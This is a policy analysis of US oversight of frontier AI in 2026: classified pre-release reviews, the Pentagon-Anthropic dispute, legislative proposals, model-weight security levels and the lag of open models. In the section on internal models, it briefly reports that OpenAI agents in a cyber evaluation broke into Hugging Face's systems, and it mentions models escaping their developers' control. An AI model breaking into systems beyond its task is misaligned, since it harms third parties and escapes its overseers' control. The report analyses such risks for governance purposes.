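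There was also no procedure for testing the government's claim. The letter did not include specific reasons, and Anthropic argued that the same standard would stop nearly all of the industry's new releases, since every known safeguard has some weakness. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, made a similar objection. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted Congress to create that power by statute, with clear and public rules.

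Some observers suspected a different motive, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February after a dispute over military uses of its models. Just Security said the lack of any public explanation encouraged this speculation. The timing points more towards the Amazon report, and OpenAI was also under pressure. On 26 June, at officials' request but without an order, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. It had shared their names with the government.

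## The secret federal review of frontier models

Ten days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks much less of AI companies. It invites them to show the government their most capable commercial models before release, so that officials can run a classified test of how well the models find and exploit software flaws.

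### What the order asks for

Trump had planned to sign a broader version in May. He called off the ceremony after several technology executives reportedly objected, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

The text he signed on 2 June, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process with four parts:

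1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities and after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets and intellectual property.
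4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

Suppose a company wants to give a model to 20 banks and power companies on 1 March and sell it to the public on 1 April. Government testers could start work as early as 30 January, because the order allows them up to 30 days before the partners get the model, although some news reports counted the 30 days back from the public release. A company that allowed only five days would still be within the order's terms. If the testers found something alarming on the last day, the order would give them no power to stop the release. They would have to persuade the company or use another law, as the Commerce Department did on 12 June.

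Trump also included a clause stating that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security argues that he could not have imposed such a system anyway without a statute, and the order does not cite one. But a company could not easily hold the government to the clause, because the order's standard closing terms give nobody a right they can enforce in court.

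The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking would not count as covered even if it could help someone make a dangerous biological virus. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers the clause ruling out mandatory licensing the most important part of the order, but points out that the benchmark would provide a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which a workable mandatory system would need.

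The order also has a defensive purpose. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies and officials can coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

Officials began deciding who could use new models before they had finished designing the review process. In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, they pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of administration-approved partners, according to PYMNTS. The restricted stage lasted two weeks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models to approve.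 He blamed officials who had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed.

The framework was ready around the order's deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported its completion on 3 August. The White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details, according to Semafor. People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would apply only to the most capable American models and exempt cheaper ones. That week, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that members of Congress had criticized the administration's approach as ad hoc.

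OpenAI had therefore released GPT-5.6 before the framework existed, under an informal arrangement that resembled it. The public knows little about how officials have treated models since August. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish a review's results or even say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

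### Following Astra through the review

OpenAI has said more about one model, Astra, than most developers have about theirs. In early August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. OpenAI defines a critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organizations to evaluate the model before release.

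OpenAI later concluded that Astra had reached the critical level and began a limited release on 3 September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for federal review and the process had been "productive".

| Part of the process | What is public about Astra | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| The developer approaches the government | OpenAI promised a review in August; Altman later confirmed that the company had submitted the model | When OpenAI submitted it |
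| The National Security Agency's director decides whether the model is covered | Nothing | The decision, the score and the threshold |
| The government gets up to 30 days of access | Altman's one-word verdict | How long the testers had, what they found and whether OpenAI changed anything as a result |
| Both sides choose trusted partners | OpenAI began with a limited set of organizations | Whether officials chose or approved them |

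OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks after it promised to ask for evaluations. If the agencies received the model only after that promise, they had less than the 30 days the order allows. But they may have started earlier, since the order lets developers approach the government while a model is still in development.

Customers can therefore read OpenAI's definition of a dangerous model and its view that Astra meets it, but they cannot find out what the government thinks or whether its testers disagreed with OpenAI.

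### Should the test be secret?

During the Cold War, the government kept nuclear weapon designs secret, and nobody could buy the weapons. By contrast, anyone with a subscription may be able to use a frontier model, but only people with clearances can see how the government judged it. Ordinary classification rules allow this secrecy because the National Security Agency produces the benchmark itself.

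The agency has good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A realistic hacking test might include unrepaired software flaws, and publishing those would help attackers. Even a test built from old flaws could reveal which methods the agency uses and which defences it finds difficult. Developers might also train their models on published questions, and a high score would then show little about a model's general ability.

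The Semafor columnist who discussed the framework accepts part of this case. He compares secret model reviews unfavourably with drug approvals and car safety tests, which the public can inspect. But he thinks the process is mainly useful for giving the government early knowledge of what new models can do. That knowledge could help it attack and defend computer systems, and he thinks it would be reasonable for the government to keep it secret. He also doubts that officials are hiding much, because nobody yet has a reliable way to certify a model as safe.

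These arguments support keeping the test questions secret, and perhaps the detailed results, but they are much less persuasive for the rest of the framework. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how long a review takes, which official makes the decision or how a company can dispute it. OpenAI's public definition of a critical model also shows that a threshold can be described without revealing any test questions.

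An exact passing score is harder to publish safely, because a company that knew the cut-off might adjust its model to score just below it. Tech Policy Press suggests a public threshold based on computing power or general ability, so that developers know whether they face a review, and classified tests for the models that meet it. Export controls already combine public thresholds with secret assessments.

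A screen based on computing power would need regular updates. If training methods improve as fast as Aschenbrenner assumed, a fixed limit would soon miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch. A screen based on what models can do would stay useful longer but would be harder to define.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the National Security Agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government officials would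 still make the final decision.

Liu's plan would let qualified people check the benchmark without making it public, which answers much of the case for secrecy. But the centres would be less independent of the government, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency. They might be more willing to point out a badly designed question than to tell an important customer that the whole test was misconceived.

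She also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners. A hospital or small security company that wants early access to a covered model cannot tell whether it qualifies, while a larger company may have an advantage only because its executives know the right officials. Publishing the criteria would not reveal anything about the test.

Foreign governments have a similar problem. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing their models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5 before its June launch. If American officials discouraged such cooperation, they would lose a second set of experienced testers, and allies would have to rely on American findings that they might not be allowed to see.

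### How voluntary is the review?

Think tanks from different political camps have concluded that companies have little real choice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the order a de facto system of involuntary approval and cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party, reached much the same view. Axios described a "shadow AI policy" in which the administration opposes regulation in principle but intervenes with one company at a time.

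The two June cases are good evidence that officials were willing to pressure companies. A company that had watched the government take Fable 5 offline in an afternoon would think carefully before refusing a request. But both came before the framework was finished, and there is no public case of officials punishing a company for declining a review under it. Companies do not have to say whether they took part, so outsiders would probably not hear about a refusal.

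The review is also less orderly than the term "licensing system" suggests. A company that needs a licence usually knows what it must show, how long the decision will take and how to appeal. The judges in Bernstein's case faulted the encryption rules for lacking such safeguards. An informal request leaves a company more freedom on paper, but even less protection against government pressure, because there is no formal refusal to challenge.

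Some companies may want the review because they learn what government hackers think of their safeguards, and because a completed review makes a sudden order like the one in June less likely. Altman's praise is consistent with that, although a chief executive who depends on the government's goodwill would be unlikely to criticize it in public.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The companies had already seen what could happen when one of them refused the government. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's Claude was among the first frontier models the department could use on classified networks, but the company's terms prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

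The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials argued that Congress and military commanders should decide how the armed forces use their tools, and that a supplier should not be able to veto an operation. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable to control weapons by themselves. It also argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of someone's life.

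In late February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic a deadline to accept the department's terms. He threatened both to declare the company a supply-chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

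On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which the department formally issued in early March. Congress had created this power mainly to let the military exclude suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage, but officials used it against an American company over a disagreement about contract terms. The designation could also stop other defence contractors from using Claude in their military work.

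Anthropic sued in two courts because the Defense Department had issued its designations under two separate laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked one designation and the president's instruction to agencies. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Anthropic could therefore keep working with civilian agencies, but the Defense Department could continue to exclude it. Neither ruling settled whether the designations were lawful.

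Anthropic's relations with the White House improved faster than the litigation progressed. By August officials were discussing the testing framework with the company, and in December it joined a White House meeting on AI safety commitments. Neither contact shows that the Defense Department had withdrawn its designation.

The dispute shows that the government had considerable power as a customer. Few companies can withstand having every defence contractor reconsider whether to use their product. The government's actions also showed how much the department needed Claude. Trump gave it six months to phase the model out, and Hegseth would have had no reason to threaten to compel supply if a replacement had been easy to find. An official later described this reliance as a shocking realization.

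The department did not depend on any one company for long, though. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement to supply models for classified work. Having several capable suppliers made it easier for the government to drop one that refused its terms. In 2001, by contrast, officials had benefited from there being only one seller of satellite images.

By summer, the Defense Department also may have needed help from Anthropic, which it had declared a risk to the department's systems. Trump's June order then gave the National Security Agency, part of the department, the job of identifying the most capable models so that hospitals and banks could use them for defence. If Anthropic's models were among the best at finding software flaws, as the company's tests suggested, officials could not do that job well without its help.

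### Models that stay inside the company

The 30 days of access come before a developer releases a covered model to trusted partners. A company that used a model only for its own research might never make such a release. It could ask for a review while the model was still in development, but nothing in the order would prompt it to.

This is a serious gap, because a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a group of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A review tied to public release would have come too late. A company could also use a model that does AI research to help build a more capable successor without ever releasing the first model.

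In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organizations asked Senate leaders to require independent examinations of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. The groups complained that the public and lawmakers could not tell whether companies were keeping even their own safety promises.

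Internal deployment is difficult to regulate because developers run unfinished models all the time. A company that trains a model for three months and saves a version every day has about 90 versions, and engineers may test many of them. A 30-day review of each would be impossible. A workable rule would need to apply at particular moments, such as when staff first let a model run for long periods with access to the internet or to the company's own code.

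### Proposals for mandatory review

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release and before the release of any substantially modified version. Developers would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and would look at chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking.

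A company would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline. That would protect companies from indefinite delay. It could also let a dangerous model through because the agency had too few staff to finish its review in time, a real possibility if several companies submitted models in the same month.

Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations cannot replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. This is probably true of most private testers, but it is less true of the federally funded centres that Liu proposes, whose staff already do classified work.

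Anthropic has privately offered Congress a different plan, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, which summarizes a Politico report. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess AI companies periodically and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. To shut a model down, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, who could act only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

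The bill would have prevented the June order against Anthropic's models, because it would stop any other federal agency or official from halting a model. Officials would have had to show a judge that a method for finding several software flaws was about to cause a disaster, and the public evidence fell far short of that. Requiring a judge's approval need not be slow, since courts can issue emergency orders within hours. The requirement that the harm be "imminent" is more questionable, because there might be no clear warning before an attack using a stolen or misused model began, and by then suspending the model might not help.

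A third proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), appeared in November. It is an appeal to the public and would treat AI much as the United States treats nuclear materials and dangerous germs. It has no named author, so its political support is hard to judge.

Several agencies would first agree on a scale of hazard levels and publish it within six months. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would help write it. Each level would require its own safeguards, much as laboratories handling deadlier germs must follow stricter biosafety rules. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

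Federal examiners would then work inside the companies developing the most advanced models. They would have full access to the models and buildings, and would check the safeguards during a model's development. They could not interfere in business decisions or in what a model may output, except on matters of national security. The proposal compares them to the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear plants, and to the Defense Department staff stationed in weapons factories.

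The plan would fix two of the main faults in the current review. Companies would know the standard in advance, and examiners could see models that were never released. But hazard levels are easier to set for nuclear sites, where officials can measure how much radioactive material a building holds. A model's abilities are harder to measure and can grow after release, when users give it better tools or find better ways to instruct it, so it might belong in a higher level within a few months.

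Resident examiners would also be expensive. Placing ten at each of six companies, at $300,000 a year per examiner, would cost $18 million a year, not counting computers or management. Examiners who spent years in one company's offices might also come to share its view of what counts as a reasonable risk, a long-standing worry in banking supervision.

The proposal's legal penalties apply mainly to AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Suppliers would have to test these systems independently before use and disclose known risks. Suppliers that knowingly hid serious dangers or recklessly ignored warnings could be liable for the resulting harm. The proposal is much less clear about what would happen to a company whose civilian model failed an examiner's check.

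| Plan | When the government looks at a model | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Before trusted partners get it, if the developer volunteers | Nobody, under the order itself |
| American AI Security Act | Before first release and after major changes | The National Security Agency in effect, if it finishes its review on time |
| Anthropic's draft bill | When a registered evaluator reports an imminent danger | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
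| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Throughout development | Not specified |

### The review at the end of 2026

The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner wrote about it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian testing office, had tested Fable 5's safeguards. By then it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress had begun asking why. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

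The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its director in April lasted only days, and his replacement resigned within months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. Critics feared this would let politics influence the findings. Others thought closer contact with the president might bring the centre more money, which it needs to test every major new model.

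The administration has also worked on a separate agreement, the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September. On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying it out. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aimed to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord may cover models in internal use better than the classified review does, because the companies promised controls to keep models from unexpectedly getting into other computer systems. But those promises are voluntary too, and each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

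Congress may replace some of this with law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill, to add audits of companies that use AI to build new models, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democrats would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto, and Trump had already rejected a stronger version of his own order.

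## Stolen and openly released model weights

In June 2026 a Commerce Department order could cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 in an afternoon because Anthropic controlled the computers that held its weights. Such an order achieves much less once other people have weights of similar quality, which they can get by stealing a company's model or downloading a comparable one that another developer has published.

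### Copying weights and running them

Guards at a nuclear site can weigh the plutonium and notice if some is missing. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, and the copy works just as well. The thief also doesn't have to carry anything out of the building, because an ordinary one-gigabit connection can send two terabytes of weights abroad in about four and a half hours.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), explains why someone would steal a model's weights. The computing used to train GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and that for Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone with a stolen copy avoids that cost and can run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They can also remove its safeguards. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its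 time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

Anyone who steals a model still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so holding one copy requires at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Serving millions of customers would take many thousands of chips. Export controls on chips can therefore limit how widely a foreign company uses a stolen model, but an intelligence agency could probably find enough chips to run one for a few hundred hackers.

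Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that weights are easier to guard than training methods, which an employee can give away in a conversation. A company can keep its weights on a few servers and watch every attempt to read them.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, then defined five levels of protection. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

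| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Login checks that need more than a password; limits on who can reach sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
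| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a network with no outside connection; eight independent layers |

The limit on outgoing data in SL4 relies on the weights being much larger than the model's answers, which are mostly text. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to extract two terabytes, and the security team might notice in that time. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would not work and would seriously hamper legitimate use.

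At SL5, nobody could handle the weights unsupervised. Staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault. The company would write its own software or buy it from an extremely reliable supplier. It would protect the weights to the same standard as the government's most sensitive intelligence.

A company earns money from its model by answering requests over the internet, so it cannot isolate every copy. RAND recommended that engineers develop hardware that would receive requests and return answers without exposing the weights. In 2024 it concluded that no company could yet achieve SL5, the highest of its five security levels, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

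The experts broadly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the highest. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and nobody has publicly tested them against a real attack.

### Where companies stand

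AI companies do not publish independent ratings of their security on this scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have begun some SL4 work. If this one person's guess is right, most companies could resist ordinary criminals but could not reliably stop a foreign intelligence service.

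*SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version of the requirements for AI data centres at the highest security level. According to the newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes, while companies' own security teams try to improve protection without slowing development.

### Why a company spends too little

A company whose model weights are stolen loses some sales, but much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose a theft by a foreign state would cost the company $1 billion and the rest of the country $10 billion, and better security would cut the yearly chance of one from 10 percent to 2 percent. The security is then worth $80 million a year to the company and $880 million to the country as a whole. If it costs $300 million a year, a company that considers only its own losses will not buy it.

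Competition makes this worse, because strict security slows researchers down and a company that adopts it alone may release its next model later than its rivals. A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), says developers may be reluctant to invest in security if they believe their competitors are not doing so. Former employees of leading companies have said that security was lax because the companies wanted to keep moving fast.

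Companies have their own reasons to protect weights that are expensive to train. Several have published security commitments, and most have the money and skilled staff to carry them out. These incentives are probably strong enough to make companies defend against criminals and commercial spies. Companies have less incentive to defend against a foreign military, which might use a stolen model secretly without taking any of their customers.

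A rule that applied to every American developer would remove the fear of falling behind an American rival, but not a Chinese one. Part of the companies' spending would also still benefit the public, which is an argument for the government to contribute some of the money or expertise.

### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States makes private organizations protect things that matter to other people. They compared rules for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services, classified contract work and defence contractors' computers.

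Audits have found that organizations often don't follow the security practices they claim to follow. The Defense Department at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found weak login security and poorly protected information, and the department later began requiring independent assessments for many contracts. Health regulators' early rules also relied mainly on self-assessment, and proactive audits then found that many organizations lacked basic safeguards.

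Regulators also need legal power and enough staff. An electricity industry group ran voluntary grid standards for years, but some companies did not fully follow them, and in 2005 Congress gave the group power to impose penalties. The number of investigators enforcing health privacy rules fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and reported breaches rose. The chemical plant rules have been unenforceable since 2023, when Congress let the law behind them expire.

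The study then describes four options for AI:

| Option | Who would have to take part | Likely security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards set by a new law | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry group | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Low |
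| Voluntary cooperation with the government | Nobody | Low | Low |

Only the first approach would reach a developer that did not want to take part. The authors think it has the best chance of producing defences against foreign states, but it would also impose the largest costs. Under voluntary cooperation, officials could share intelligence about attackers, help a company vet staff and let government hackers test its defences. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum had already offered companies similar help.

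The cost of meeting security rules is harder for small companies to bear. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told officials and researchers that the rules for classified work and defence cybersecurity were serious barriers to government contracts. The leading AI developers are much larger and could more easily afford a security department, but a strict rule might keep new competitors out. The study proposes stricter requirements for riskier models, so a small company with a lower-risk model would have fewer requirements to meet.

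The paper's evidence supports its finding about audits better than its ranking of the options. Little public data exists on how secure organizations became under each set of rules, so the paper could not establish which approach had worked best. It also drew on interviews with relatively few current employees of AI companies.

### The January 2025 rule on weights

Once a developer openly releases a model's weights, guarding the remaining copies no longer prevents anyone from obtaining the model.

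In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of some closed models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than almost any model then on the market had used. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries could have used an exception for many transfers.

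The rule exempted all open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. The satellite rules similarly relax when a foreign company sells an equivalent picture. Because export rules generally do not cover published information, a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to even one customer in many countries, but not to post them online for everyone.

The exemption had a practical basis. Open models were then weaker than the closed models the rule was meant to cover, and researchers and small companies depended on them. A ban on publishing weights would also have invited a First Amendment challenge. But with the exemption, the rule would cover less whenever someone released a better open model, in China or anywhere else.

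On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule's main requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, so companies never had to comply. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with the many countries it put in a second tier. By then the best-known open models were coming from Chinese companies, and the rule's licence requirement for American weights would not have stopped them.

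### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers can measure how far an open model lags by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release the previous November, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on this measure.

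Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are uncertain by several points in either direction, so a one-month change may mean little.

Open models' lag in hacking ability matters more for the controls of 2026. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the best open model it had tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. On narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it performed about like Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. The institute had found a gap of six to ten months for open models tested through most of 2025.

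The result was similar in October, when the next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on a cyber index described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The two organizations used different tests, so the higher figure does not show that the gap had widened since July.

A lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used another index on which GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index, and open developers may take much longer than 3.4 months to match it.

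### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model in mid-July 2026, about two weeks after the United States lifted its order on Fable 5. No American official had to approve the release, and none could recall the model afterwards. A developer in Canada who lost access to an American model could download Kimi K3 or rent access from a company that had downloaded it.

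How well an open model could replace a closed one depended on the task. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic most of its recent growth. For those tasks, restricting American models would mainly move customers to Chinese ones.

British and American government testers jointly examined Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading US models at hacking, although better than GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. One test used 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs website code, and measured how far a model could get towards a working attack. Kimi K3 could not complete the hardest stages.

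Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing, and Moonshot cannot add safeguards to copies that other people run. The secret federal review also reportedly does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### How much time a restriction buys

If open models trail by four to seven months, restricting American companies keeps a given ability from the public for at most about that long. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026, so the British estimate implies that an open model with similar hacking ability would appear between early August and early November. Kimi K3, released in July, did not match Mythos Preview's hacking ability.

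The period starts when the closed model appears, so a slow decision leaves less of it. An order issued two months after a model's release would gain two to five months. The government issued its order on Fable 5 after three days but lifted it 18 days later, when most of the likely delay still remained.

This calculation assumes that the past lag will continue and that the tests measure the right abilities. Several things could make the period longer:

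- Public tests may flatter open models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that they understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. Epoch's four months would then be closer to eight.
- Developers of open models may learn from the answers of closed ones. A restriction that cut off those answers might slow them down.
- An unusually large advance could take longer than average to match. British testers described the improvement in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest they had seen.
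- Chinese companies might stop publishing their best weights. Alibaba already offers some of its models only as an online service. The Chinese government could still use such a model, but a criminal could not download it.

Other factors could shorten it. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, notes that standard tests run a model in simple software rather than with the coding tools it was trained to use. An attacker with better tools might get better results from an open model than the testers did. The computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance also fell between 2012 and 2023, halving about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that rate, a developer starting seven months later would need only about 55 percent as much computing, if it knew the newer methods.

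Attackers may not need a frontier model. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. Restricting a better American model would not have prevented this.

A thief could avoid the delay entirely. A foreign agency that copied a model's weights the day training finished would have the model months before any open developer caught up, and perhaps before the American public could use it. A government that restricts a model's release but secures its weights only to SL2 or SL3 may therefore keep the model from customers but not from the foreign state it worries about most.

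A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to look for flaws, as Anthropic's partners did in Project Glasswing. But someone must then write the fixes, and users must install them. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. A critic quoted by The Next Web replied that hospitals can't change their tactics as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can do so in a week.

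## What made control hold or fail across the cases

Ownership is a common explanation for why the US government still keeps its plutonium under guard while no government can recall Kimi K3. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* argues that the atomic bomb project was the opposite of AI because Washington initiated and oversaw all of it and understood the science. Physicists had started both the research and the secrecy before much federal money arrived, so this overstates Washington's role at the beginning. But the cases allow a test of the broader claim. If state ownership makes control possible, control should have held where the state paid and failed where private firms did.

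In the table, control lasts until the public or a rival has the technology, or until the government gives up the restriction.

| Case | Who paid | Who bought | Scarce physical input | Other suppliers | Legal power used | How long control lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | US government | US government | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Soviet Union from 1949, Britain from 1952 | Restricted Data; state ownership of materials | About four years for the basic design; controls on materials continue |
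| Transistor | AT&T | The military at first, then mostly other buyers | None | Manufacturers that AT&T licensed | None | Never began; public after about six months |
| Laser fusion | Private investors, then a federal contract | No commercial customers | Large lasers | US weapons laboratories; foreign laboratories | Restricted Data | Until 1972 for the main principles, and 1992 or 1993 for the X-ray method |
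| SILEX enrichment | Silex Systems and USEC, which the state owned until 1998 | Potentially, nuclear power companies | Uranium | Companies using other enrichment methods | Restricted Data | From 2001 onwards |
| Encryption | GCHQ; universities with federal grants; companies | Banks, businesses and the public | None | Suppliers in many countries | Secrecy orders; export licences | About three years for GCHQ's discovery; about five for strong browsers abroad |
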